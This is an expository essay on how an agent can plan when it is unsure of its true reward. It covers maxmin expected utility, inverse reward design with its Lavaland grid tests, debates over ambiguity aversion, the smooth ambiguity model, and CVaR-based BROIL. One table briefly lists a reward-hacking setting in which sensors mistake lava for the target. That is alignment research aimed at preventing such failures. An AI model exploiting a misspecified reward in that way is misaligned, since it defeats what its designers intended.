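The penalty helped on all three sets, and on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. Selecting by the penalty alone reached 79.8% on GSM8K at $N = 512$ when the second network predicted the reward model's layers, but only 72.9% in a matching run where it predicted a random network's output. These results come from one small language model and mainly one reward model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

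The penalty has the form of aversion. Yu and colleagues present it as a lower confidence bound, an estimate meant to fall below the true reward. It is not shrinkage, because it lowers a strange answer's score even when that score is already low. They note that the optimal method in their simplified setting is to project each answer onto the trusted directions and ignore the rest. Like shrinkage, projection would raise the score of an answer that the irrelevant directions had pushed down, but the penalty lowers it further.

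Its success is easier to explain as shrinkage. Each answer is either right or wrong, so accuracy is the average true reward. An ambiguity-averse agent would give up some of that average to avoid doubt, but here the penalty increased it, so a neutral agent would want the penalty too. The results on the harder sets also fit the formula $m + k(x - m)$ if the prior mean $m$ is lower for atypical answers. That is plausible because typical answers follow the required format, and in the examples Yu and colleagues examined, the strange high-scoring answers ignored the format and were wrong. When the reward model is fairly reliable, as on GSM8K, $k$ is high and the best ranking uses both the score and the prior. When the reward model is nearly useless, $k$ is close to zero and the agent should rank by $m$ alone, which amounts to selecting by the penalty.

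So the penalty is better understood as a rough form of shrinkage that is accurate only near the top of the list. At the bottom it moves scores the wrong way, but this makes little difference in best-of-N, which never returns an answer from there. The error would matter more for an agent that had to choose between several bad options, some familiar and some strange.

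## The case for planning against the worst reward hypothesis

When its prior over reward hypotheses may be wrong, an agent can consider a set of probability distributions over those hypotheses and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable one. Economists developed this rule for uncertainty about facts long before anyone applied it to designed rewards.

### Maxmin expected utility

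Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which they published in final form in 1989, started from Ellsberg's unknown urn. They suggested that someone betting on it has too little information to form one prior, and so considers a set of priors and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility. If $C$ is the set, the value of an option $f$ is

$$V(f)=\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

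Choosing the option with the highest $V$ is called *maxmin expected utility*. When the uncertainty is about the true reward, the agent maximises $\min_{p\in C}\sum_w p(w)V_w(\pi)$, where $C$ is the set of distributions it regards as reasonable. If the office robot regards any $p(w_1)$ between 0.4 and 0.6 as reasonable, Bet on intent is worth $0.4 \times 10 = 4$, the same as Steady and less than Coin. If $C$ contains every distribution, the least favourable one puts all its probability on the worst hypothesis, and the formula reduces to $\min_w V_w(\pi)$. This is the rule of the worst-case agent, which values Bet on intent at 0.

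Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences. Ordinary expected utility theory has an *independence* axiom, under which someone who prefers $f$ to $g$ should still prefer $f$ after both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. The worst-case robot violates this axiom. It prefers Steady, whose worst case is 4, to filing by date, whose worst case is 0. But its preference reverses if each is mixed half and half with filing by subject, which is worth 0 under $w_1$ and 10 under $w_2$. The mixture with Steady has expected returns of 2 and 7, so its worst case is 2. The mixture with filing by date has expected returns of 5 and 5, so its worst case is 5. Filing by subject does well under the reward where filing by date does badly, so it hedges filing by date but not Steady.

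Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third option has the same value in every state, and so can't hedge anything. They call this *certainty-independence*. They add an *uncertainty aversion* axiom, which requires that if an agent is indifferent between two options, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Their remaining axioms are standard, for example that the agent can rank any two options. They prove that an agent satisfies all of these axioms exactly when it acts as though it maximises the minimum expected utility over some set $C$. Unless the agent is indifferent between everything, its preferences also determine $C$ uniquely. So anyone who rejects the rule must reject at least one of the axioms.

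### What a set adds to a single posterior

A set of probability distributions can show how much evidence supports a probability. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, gives the example of an oddly shaped object with sides marked A and B. Someone who knows nothing about how it lands might give A a probability of 50%. If a trustworthy friend then reports that it landed on A in half of 500 earlier throws, the probability stays at 50% although the evidence is much better. With a set of distributions, the probability of A might range from 10% to 90% before the report and lie close to 50% afterwards.

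A standard Bayesian does take the friend's evidence into account, in that a few more throws after the first 500 would hardly move the 50%. But the evidence doesn't change how much the next bet is worth to the Bayesian. For the maxmin agent, a bet that pays 10 on A is worth 1 before the report and almost 5 after it.

Somebody has to choose the set, though, and a very wide set never narrows. If $C$ includes a distribution with $p(w_2)=1$, Bayes' theorem leaves that probability at 1 however much evidence for $w_1$ comes in, as long as the evidence is possible under $w_2$. Philosophers call this problem inertia. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) also points out that a larger set can reflect either less information or more caution. A robot that acts on the range from 0.4 to 0.6 may have poor evidence or a cautious builder, and nobody can tell which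 from its choices alone.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied worst-case planning to designed rewards in their 2017 work on inverse reward design. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She is thinking only of dirt paths and lawns, so her reward function doesn't account for lava. A robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through lava.

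The robot should instead work out which true rewards could have led Alice to write this proxy. Let $\xi$ be a *trajectory*, one complete run through an environment, and let $\phi(\xi)$ list its features, such as the number of steps on grass. The reward is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where the weights $w$ give the value of each feature. Alice writes down proxy weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$. She expects the robot to behave roughly optimally for those weights, and so to collect average features $\tilde\phi$. The model assumes that she tends to choose weights that lead to good behaviour, as judged by the true weights $w^*$:

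$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

A higher $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior

$$P(w \mid \tilde w,\tilde M)\propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

where $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up $\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)$ over all the proxies Alice could have written.

Suppose $\beta=1$ and Alice has only two proxies to choose from, one that sends the robot around the grass and one that sends it across. If she dislikes grass, and going around is worth 2 more to her, she picks the first proxy with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)\approx 0.88$. If she doesn't care about grass, she picks it with probability 0.5. A robot that initially thought these two hypotheses equally likely would, after receiving the first proxy, assign probability $0.88/(0.88+0.5)\approx 0.64$ to the hypothesis that she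 dislikes grass.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is 0 for every proxy, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and $\tilde Z(w)$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, what the robot learns about grass doesn't change its beliefs about lava, and the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior, whatever weight Alice's proxy gives it.

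Calculating $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly is impractical, because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a limited sample of proxies. In the second, the robot plans with Alice's proxy in the training environment and treats the resulting behaviour as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations by an expert.

The robot then draws a sample of weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ from the posterior and picks the trajectory

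$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\ \min_i\ w_i^\top\phi(\xi)$$

Some of the sampled weights penalise lava heavily, so any route through lava scores badly under at least one of them. In the paper's tests, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole trajectory.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "risk-averse" planning, but the caution is about which reward is true, since the minimum is over reward weights and not over what might happen when the robot acts. In a world with random events, the natural extension would replace $\phi(\xi)$ with its average. The rule would then be ambiguity averse but risk neutral, because a gamble with known odds would carry no penalty.

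The posterior probabilities still matter, because they affect which hypotheses turn up in the sample. A hypothesis with probability 0.01, such as that a contract is among the papers the office robot might shred, appears in about 10% of samples of size 10, 63% of samples of size 100, and almost every sample of size 1,000. The sample size therefore partly determines how cautious the robot is.

### The Lavaland tests

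Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in four settings on grid maps they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava.

| Setting | What the robot senses | What goes wrong on the test map |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | Alice never considered lava, so the proxy's weight on it means nothing |
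| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree on all training terrain | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 noisy readings for each cell | Alice fitted her reward to 1,000 samples of safe terrain |
| Classifier features | The outputs of a terrain classifier | The classifier has never seen lava and may label it as the target |

The experiments measured how often the robot entered lava. In the first two settings, a robot using inverse reward design and worst-case planning entered lava much less often than one that maximised the proxy. It did about as well with raw observations, even though Alice had given it no indicator for lava. Classifier features made the task much harder for every method, partly because the classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target.

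These tests compared the cautious robot only with a literal one, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from the posterior and how much from the worst-case rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set neutral planning aside because it ignores the uncertainty they had inferred. A defender of neutrality would dispute that, because a neutral robot's behavior still depends on the prior. If the prior for the lava weight is symmetric around 0, its mean is 0 and a neutral robot drives through lava. But if the prior reflects that unfamiliar terrain harms robots more often than it helps them, the mean is negative, and a neutral robot goes around the lava whenever the detour is short enough.

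Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case rule also makes the robot avoid unexpected good things. If the unfamiliar cell contains a pot of gold, some of the sampled weights still give it a terrible reward, so the robot stays away. The researchers expected that fixing this would require follow-up questions to the designer.

### Hedging with a coin toss

Probably the clearest difference in behaviour between the two attitudes is that an ambiguity-averse agent will sometimes choose to toss a coin when a risk-averse agent has no reason to. Suppose the office robot can file the papers by date, file them by subject, toss a fair coin to decide between the two, or file half of them each way. Assume that the two hypotheses are equally likely and that half-and-half filing is worth exactly 5 under both.

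| Option | Expected return if $w_1$ | Expected return if $w_2$ | Plain average | Square root of each outcome | Worst hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File by date | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| File by subject | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| File half each way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The coin toss raises the worst-case agent's value from 0 to 5, which is better than the 4 it gets from dusting the desk. The toss doesn't help the risk-averse agent, because the result is still 10 or 0 with equal chances. That agent does gain from hedging by filing half the papers each way, because this guarantees 5.

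The pattern holds for any two options. An expected-utility agent values an even mixture of $f$ and $g$ at $\tfrac12 U(f)+\tfrac12 U(g)$, where $U$ is its expected utility, and this can't exceed the larger of the two. For the worst-case agent,

$$\min_w\big[\tfrac12V_w(f)+\tfrac12V_w(g)\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac12\min_wV_w(f)+\tfrac12\min_wV_w(g)$$

and the left side is strictly larger whenever no single hypothesis is worst for both options.

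The same trick works with Ellsberg's Urn I. If you toss a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black, your chance of winning is exactly 1/2 whatever the urn contains, the same as with Urn II. One reason someone might still avoid Urn I is that once the coin has landed, they hold a bet on a particular colour, and the chance of drawing that colour is still unknown.

Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, build a theory on this difference in timing. Randomising protects against ambiguity only if it happens after the state is settled, because it then evens out payoffs across states. In their example, a person who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing can bet on whether either city reaches 20°C. Tossing a coin to choose the city leaves the person with an ambiguous bet either way. Akita and Nakamura argue that it may even make things worse, because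 the payoff now depends on two unfamiliar temperatures.

The designer's wishes are already fixed when the robot tosses its coin, so which case applies depends on when the robot takes the worst case, not on the order of those events. If it evaluates the whole randomised policy, $V_w(\pi)$ averages over the coin and the value is 5. If it takes the worst case after seeing the coin, each result leaves it with an option worth 0, so the coin toss is also worth 0. A robot that plans to toss the coin but reconsiders after heads will abandon the filing and dust the desk for a value of 4. If an opponent chose the hypothesis that hurts the robot most, the coin would protect the robot only if the opponent had to choose before seeing how it landed.

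With a single desk, the designer gets 10 or 0 whether or not the robot tosses a coin. Over hundreds of desks for the same designer, tossing a coin for each desk gives an average close to 5 under either hypothesis, whereas always filing by date gives 10 on every desk or 0 on every desk, depending on which hypothesis is true.

### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Several critics think nobody should want these attitudes. Nate Soares, an AI researcher writing on the forum LessWrong as So8res, describes a friend who knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet wins 60 cents on heads and loses 50 on tails, and another wins 60 cents on tails and loses 50 on heads. Whatever the true chance, at least one of them makes money on average. But the worst-case average for each is $0.4\times60-0.6\times50=-6$ cents, so the friend refuses each bet when it is offered alone but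 would take the two together, which pays 10 cents for certain.

Soares objects that the opportunity to complete the pair will often have passed. Most decisions are bets on which action is best, and they rarely arrive in matching pairs. Soares admits that this objection is fairly weak and that a rational agent might dislike ambiguity, but claims more strongly that ambiguity aversion in humans is a bias. Soares also thinks suspicion, risk aversion and the fear of losing explain much of what looks like ambiguity aversion. For example, if a bookmaker offers you even odds on a match between two players you've never heard of, a Bayesian would be wary too, because the bookmaker may know who is better.

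*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) argues that ambiguity aversion can come from misplaced suspicion. In everyday life, people who offer bets often know more or can influence the odds, so caution is a good habit, but it is a mistake to apply it to an urn that nobody has tampered with. The paper cites experiments by Yoram Halevy in which about 80% of subjects were ambiguity averse. Of the subjects who correctly combined the probabilities in two-stage gambles with known odds, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the others were averse to it. This looks more like a reasoning error than a considered preference, although some people might deliberately treat two-stage gambles differently from equivalent one-stage gambles.

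The case for worst-case planning is stronger if something biases the odds against an agent that learns its reward. A search for high-scoring policies has much the same effect as an opponent, even though the designer isn't trying to trick the agent. This is because of the optimizer's curse, in which the search tends to select policies whose reward is overestimated. A Bayesian would reply that shrinking the estimates toward the prior corrects for this. The worst-case rule is more attractive when nobody understands the errors well enough to know how much to shrink the estimates.

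The main argument for using sets of probabilities in decisions has been that ambiguity aversion is sometimes desirable. In *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?*, the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield disputes this and argues that, without that argument, we need to reconsider whether there are good reasons to use such sets when the main aim is to make good decisions.

Radzvilas and colleagues compared the two approaches by simulation. Computer players saw four new tosses of a biased coin before each game, and could then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain, at odds that varied at random. Each test had 1,000 games, and the chance of heads ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. One player was a standard Bayesian who began by treating every bias as equally likely. The others started with sets of priors and used nine different decision rules. The standard Bayesian earned significantly more on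 average, and none of the others beat it at any bias. It was also the best at avoiding net losses, which is surprising because people often defend the cautious rules as a way to avoid losses. Some cautious players abstained so often that they had few winnings to cover their losses.

The simulation gave the Bayesian an exactly correct model of the coin and new data before every bet. A robot with a rough model of its designer and a few observations has neither advantage. So these results are good evidence against ambiguity aversion where data are plentiful and the model is sound, but weaker evidence against it for designed rewards.

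### Paying not to know

A more serious objection is that ambiguity-averse agents defeat their own aims when they decide in stages. In Ellsberg's single urn, a worst-case agent prefers bet IV, on black or yellow, to bet III, on red or yellow, because bet IV wins with probability 2/3 and bet III's probability could be as low as 1/3. Suppose the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before it has to choose. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If not, red now has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black has one between 0 and 2/3. The agent therefore picks red, so it ends up with bet III, which it had originally ranked lower.

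Al-Najjar and Weinstein find every way an agent could respond to this embarrassing. An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind will pay a small fee for the chance to take bet IV, then end up with bet III, which it could have had for free. An agent that does foresee it would rather commit to bet IV without learning whether the ball is yellow. If it values money linearly, it would give up as much as \$33 to avoid the information. An agent that forces itself to keep to its plan picks black, but would have picked red if yellow had paid nothing, so its choice depends on the payoff for yellow even though it knows the ball isn't yellow. They compare this to letting sunk costs affect a decision.

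*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) proves a similar result without assuming the worst-case rule. It mainly assumes that the agent can rank all its options consistently, ignores possibilities it has ruled out, will pay a little for what it prefers, and foresees its own rational choices. For example, suppose the office robot prefers a ticket worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads, which it holds, to a ticket worth 10 if the designer wants date order. It also prefers a ticket worth 10 if the coin lands tails to one worth 10 if the designer wants subject order. Someone offers to tell the robot whether the coin matches the designer's preference, with heads matching date order and tails matching subject order.

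After a match, the heads ticket and the date ticket pay the same. After a mismatch, the heads ticket pays exactly when the subject ticket does, and the date ticket pays exactly when the tails ticket does. Suppose that after a mismatch the robot would like the date ticket at least as much as the heads ticket. Then it will like the date ticket at least as much whichever message it hears, although it prefers the heads ticket now. If its heads ticket has a tiny drawback, the robot can foresee swapping it for the date ticket, so it pays a small fee to avoid the message. But it could have kept the heads ticket without the fee by refusing every trade. If the robot would instead prefer the heads ticket after a mismatch, the same argument works with the tails and subject tickets.

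The worst-case robot values the heads ticket at 5 before the message. After a match, the chance of heads equals the chance that the designer wants date order (or subject order, after a mismatch). That chance could be anything, so the robot values the ticket at 0 whichever message arrives.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that these results show a trade-off rather than a mistake. An agent can't combine complete freedom in its attitude to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and a guarantee that it will carry out its original plan. It has to give up at least part of one. Siniscalchi agrees that it is irrational to fail to foresee your own choices and so end up paying for something that was free. But the agent that avoids information still values it. The agent also values commitment, and here it can commit only by staying ignorant. Siniscalchi argues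 that if Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this embarrassing, that reflects their own preferences and not a general rule of rationality.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated part of this reply. A smoker throws away cigarettes because reasoning can't remove the craving, but an ambiguity-averse agent needs protection only from its own way of handling uncertainty, which it could change. This seems a strong point against ambiguity aversion in people. It is weaker for a robot, because its builder may be able to bind it directly to a plan, so that it doesn't need to avoid information.

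Bradley (2015) defends Ellsberg's choices from within Bayesian theory by suggesting that chances of a good thing can have diminishing value, so that going from no chance to 1/3 matters more than going from 1/3 to 2/3. Someone who feels this way prefers a known chance of 1/3 to an even mixture of 0 and 2/3, and a known chance of 2/3 to an even mixture of 1/3 and 1. These are the usual choices in Ellsberg's single urn. The person has ordinary probabilities and averages over them in the standard way, but cares about the chances themselves as well as the prizes.

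Nehring (2016) argues that models which accept Ellsberg's choices as rational simply by dropping an axiom give little basis for distinguishing a reasoned response to poor evidence from an arbitrary quirk. A builder who wants a robot to plan against the worst reward hypothesis therefore needs a separate reason, and the best one available is distrust of the robot's posterior.

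## The case for graded aversion across reward hypotheses

The worst-case rule gives a hypothesis as much influence at a probability of 0.01 as at 0.5. A designer who wants the agent to be cautious about the true reward but still use its posterior can use graded aversion instead. Economists do this by averaging a curved function of each hypothesis's value. Researchers working on learned rewards have more often used *CVaR* (conditional value at risk), the average result over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

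### Where u and φ act

The graded agent that applied a square root to each hypothesis's expected return was a simple case of a model from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. The full model values an option at

$$\sum_w p(w)\,\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_w[u(X)]\big)$$

where $X$ is the return from one run and $\mathbb{E}_w$ averages over what might happen if $w$ is true. The utility function $u$ acts on every possible outcome and sets the agent's attitude to risk, while $\varphi$ acts on a single number for each hypothesis and sets its attitude to ambiguity.

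In a working version from 2003, Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three assumptions. An agent that knows the odds maximises the average of $u$. When it bets on which hypothesis is true, it also maximises an average, using its probabilities $p(w)$, but possibly with a different utility function $v$. It treats every option as a bet on the hypotheses that pays the option's certainty equivalent, $u^{-1}(\mathbb{E}_w[u(X)])$, under each hypothesis $w$. The agent therefore averages $v(u^{-1}(\mathbb{E}_w[u(X)]))$, so $\varphi$ is $v$ applied after $u^{-1}$. In this model, an agent is ambiguity averse when $\varphi$ is concave, which happens exactly when $v$ is more concave than $u$, meaning that the agent is more risk averse about which hypothesis is true than about outcomes with known odds.

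If the office robot has square-root utility for both kinds of bet, $\varphi$ is a straight line and the robot values Coin and Bet on intent equally, at 2.5. It is averse to risk but neutral about ambiguity. If $v(x)=x^{1/4}$ instead, $\varphi$ is the square-root function, and the robot still values Coin at 2.5 but values Bet on intent at only about 0.6.

With a straight $\varphi$, the two averages merge into one and the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. At the other extreme, Klibanoff and colleagues prove that the agent's choices approach those of the worst-case agent as $-\varphi''/\varphi'$, their measure of ambiguity aversion, grows without limit. Suppose the robot files the papers by date but adds a short subject index, which makes the job worth 9 under $w_1$ and 1 under $w_2$. With a risk-neutral $u$, its certainty equivalents are:

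| $\varphi(x)$ | $p(w_1)=0.5$ | $p(w_1)=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ (neutral) | 5 | 8.9 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 4 | 8.9 |
| $\ln x$ | 3 | 8.8 |
| $-1/x$ | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| $-x^{-10}$ | 1.07 | 1.6 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 |

Moderate aversion matters a great deal when the evidence is evenly split and hardly at all once it is strong.

The square-root robot is indifferent between the indexed filing and Steady, since both are worth 4 to it. Suppose it has already earned 50 points on other jobs, regardless of what the designer wants here. The filing now brings its total to 59 or 51, with a certainty equivalent of 54.9, while Steady brings it to 54, so it files. People seem to behave a little like this, becoming less ambiguity averse as they become better off. For a robot whose reward scale has an arbitrary zero, this effect of earlier points is probably an accident that the builder would rather avoid, and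 an exponential $\varphi$ avoids it.

### Can choices reveal φ?

Suppose an auditor knows that a robot is neutral about coins and finds that it values Bet on intent at 2.5. The robot might have a square-root $\varphi$ and a $p(w_1)$ of 1/2, or a straight $\varphi$ and a $p(w_1)$ of 1/4. The auditor can distinguish these cases by also asking how much the robot values filing by subject. If that value is also 2.5, a straight $\varphi$ would require $p(w_2)$ to be 1/4 as well, and the probabilities would add up to 1/2 instead of 1.

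Economists have argued for years over whether this works in general. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, used two Ellsberg-style thought experiments to question the model's foundations and its claim to separate ambiguity from the attitude towards it. The problem is that the second assumption treats people as ordinary expected-utility maximisers when they bet on the contents of an unknown urn, although someone who dislikes betting on a draw from that urn should presumably dislike betting on its contents even more. *On the smooth ambiguity model*, a reply by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, argues that the model handles both experiments without difficulty.

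In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (2022), Denti and Pomatto avoid the dispute by using only choices between ordinary options. They prove that these choices determine the agent's probabilities and its $\varphi$, up to a change of scale, provided the agent believes that the full facts would reveal which hypothesis is true. They look for events that obey the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same payoff under $w_2$, changing that shared payoff never affects the choice between them, because the formula adds a separate term for each hypothesis. The principle can fail for a scanner jam, because its consequences are averaged with others inside $\varphi$. The events that obey the principle are therefore the ones the agent is ambiguity averse about.

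An agent that includes $w$ in the state meets their condition automatically, since the full facts then include what the designer wants. In practice, an auditor may never learn $w$, so may have to rely on hypothetical choices.

Data on real choices can still be insufficient to identify both $u$ and $\varphi$. Polemarchakis, Selden and Song (2025), in *Identification of smooth ambiguity*, give an example of two investors with the same beliefs and the same $\varphi$ but different $u$, who would buy the same assets at every price. One of their remedies is to add an asset whose odds are the same under every hypothesis. Choices between that asset and a safe one depend only on $u$, so the other choices can then be used to identify $\varphi$. Coin serves this purpose for the office robot.

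Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, asks whether an agent that becomes less cautious as its prospects improve has changed its attitude to the same doubts or changed its beliefs, and measures the two separately at each level of wellbeing. To measure the robot's beliefs about the scanner under one hypothesis, we raise its payoff slightly if the scanner works and lower it if the scanner jams. The exchange rate that leaves the robot indifferent to such trades in both directions gives the odds. If $\varphi$ is suitably curved, no such rate exists for trades between hypotheses, so small trades also reveal the boundaries between hypotheses. Larger trades between hypotheses then recover their weights and the shape of $\varphi$.

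The method needs at least three hypotheses, because one has to offset the net effect of changes to the other two. The office robot has only two, so it would need a third, such as alphabetical order. A robot's builder can read $\varphi$ from the code, so identification matters more for trained systems, whose attitudes nobody wrote down, and for learning how cautious a designer would like a robot to be.

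### Reducing two stages to one

A more basic objection is that the distinction disappears if the agent multiplies the probabilities. Bet on intent then becomes an even chance of 10, just like Coin. Someone who always reduces two-stage lotteries to one stage in this way has a straight $\varphi$, so on this view an agent with a curved $\varphi$ is just failing to multiply the probabilities.

In Halevy's experiments, nearly everyone who reduced compound lotteries (combined their probabilities correctly) was neutral about ambiguity, which seems to support the objection. But *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) found a much weaker link. Almost a quarter of the subjects who reduced compound lotteries were not neutral about ambiguity, and all of these came from the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the sample.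 Most of the ambiguity-neutral subjects did not reduce compound lotteries. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, found that most people reduced simple compound lotteries with objective odds, and that attitudes to ambiguity were much more closely related to attitudes to compound lotteries with a subjective stage.

So people can multiply probabilities correctly and still treat their own guesses differently from known odds. Denti and Pomatto's version of the model allows this because the agent can reduce any lottery with objective odds and still apply a curved $\varphi$ to its own hypotheses.

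That answers the charge of bad arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the curve is a good idea. The best reason to use it is distrust of $p(w)$, which $\varphi$ measures rather poorly. A robot that gives $w_1$ a probability of 1/2 because half of 10,000 similar designers wanted date order applies the same discount as a robot that gives it 1/2 because it has no information. The discount depends on how far the hypotheses disagree about an option, not on how good the evidence behind the probabilities is. To give the first robot a smaller discount, a builder would have to choose a less curved $\varphi$ by hand.

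### CVaR on the running example

CVaR has one parameter, $q$, and averages an option's value over the fraction $q$ of the posterior where the option does worst. Bet on intent is worth 0 under the worse half of the robot's posterior and 10 under the better half. With $q=0.75$, the average covers the worse half and a quarter from the better half, which gives $(0.5\times0+0.25\times10)/0.75\approx3.33$. For any $q$ of at least 1/2, the value is $10-5/q$.

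| Fraction $q$ | Steady | Coin | Bet on intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 0.83 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Coin's value stays at 5 throughout because the average is over hypotheses, and Coin's expected return is the same under both. When the scanner is broken, the robot files by date if $q$ is above 5/6 and dusts if $q$ is below 5/6. At $p(w_1)=0.99$ that threshold drops to about 0.017, and even a robot with $q=0.05$ values Bet on intent at 8.

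CVaR is also the worst-case average over a set of distributions. The set contains every distribution that gives each hypothesis $w$ a probability of at most $p(w)/q$. The average is lowest when the worst hypotheses get as much probability as this limit allows, and that lowest average is the CVaR. At $q=5/6$, the limit for each hypothesis is $0.5/0.833=0.6$, so the robot behaves as though $p(w_1)$ could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The maxmin agent also valued Bet on intent at 4 under that range. Unlike the maxmin agent's range, this one follows the posterior as evidence comes in, so it doesn't get stuck.

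Unlike the square root, CVaR ranks the options the same way whether or not 50 points are earned elsewhere, because adding 50 points under every hypothesis raises every option's CVaR by 50.

### BROIL and its linear program

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, brought CVaR to posteriors over rewards. Their method, BROIL, picks the policy that maximises

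$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_w[V_w(\pi)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q[V_w(\pi)]$$

where both terms range over the posterior on $w$. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the neutral agent and $\lambda=0$ gives pure CVaR. (Brown and colleagues write $\alpha$ for $1-q$, so their $\alpha=0.95$ means the worst 5%.)

For a known environment with finitely many states, this is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$. Then the expected return is a weighted sum of visits, $V_w=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)R_w(s,a)$, which is linear in $x$. The visits must also balance. Those to each state $s'$ come either from starting there, with probability $p_0(s')$, or from an earlier state:

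$$\sum_a x(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a),\qquad x\ge0$$

Any $x$ that satisfies these equations corresponds to a policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{b}x(s,b)$.

It remains to make CVaR linear. For sampled hypotheses $w_1,\dots,w_N$ with probabilities $p_i$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q=\max_\sigma\Big(\sigma-\frac1q\sum_i p_i\max(0,\ \sigma-V_{w_i})\Big)$$

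Raising $\sigma$ by one point adds 1 to the expression and subtracts $1/q$ times the probability of the hypotheses with values below $\sigma$. The best $\sigma$ is therefore where that probability reaches $q$, and there the expression equals the average over the worst fraction. For Bet on intent at $q=0.75$, the best $\sigma$ is 10, which gives $10-5/0.75\approx3.33$ again. The inner maximum isn't linear, so we replace it with a new variable $z_i$ and the constraints $z_i\ge0$ and $z_i\ge\sigma-V_{w_i}$. Since a larger $z_i$ only lowers the objective, the solver sets it to the smallest value allowed, which equals the original maximum. The problem is then linear in $x$, $\sigma$ and $z$. Once they had the posterior, Brown and colleagues solved a grid with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop.

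They also offer a version that replaces $V_w(\pi)$ with $V_w(\pi)-V_w(\pi_E)$, where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. A constant added to every return under one hypothesis then cancels out, so the choice of zero point no longer matters. The unit of reward still has to be set by convention, and in their tests with demonstrations they scale every sampled weight vector to length 1.

### What BROIL did in tests

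Brown and colleagues' first test concerned machines that age through four states. Not replacing parts cost little on average but had a small chance of costing a great deal, and this risk grew with the machine's age. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and $q=0.01$, the neutral policy never replaced any parts. The pure CVaR policy always replaced them in the oldest state and did so at random in the two middle states, hedging by randomizing as ambiguity aversion predicts. Policies between these two gave up a little average return for a large gain in CVaR.

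In the second test, a demonstration on a grid showed some preference for white cells over red ones but left unclear how bad the red cells were. BROIL did better than a worst-case method and a risk-neutral one on both average return and CVaR. However, Brown and colleagues computed both scores from the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against, so the test didn't measure how BROIL performs when the posterior is wrong.

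*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movement and unknown environments. The agent runs its current policy, scores the same runs under every sampled hypothesis, and finds $\sigma$. It then adjusts the policy, giving extra weight to the hypotheses whose scores are at or below $\sigma$. With $\lambda=0.8$ and $q=0.05$, those hypotheses get a weight of $0.8+0.2/0.05=4.8$ times their probability, and the rest get 0.8 times theirs.

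In their TrashBot task, a simulated robot had to infer from three comparisons between demonstrations that it should pick up trash and keep out of a grey border. These are some of the results, averaged over ten training runs:

| Method | Cautious about | Trash collected | Steps in grey border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | Neither | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| RAIL | Outcomes | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Policy-gradient BROIL | True reward | 8.4 | 0.1 |

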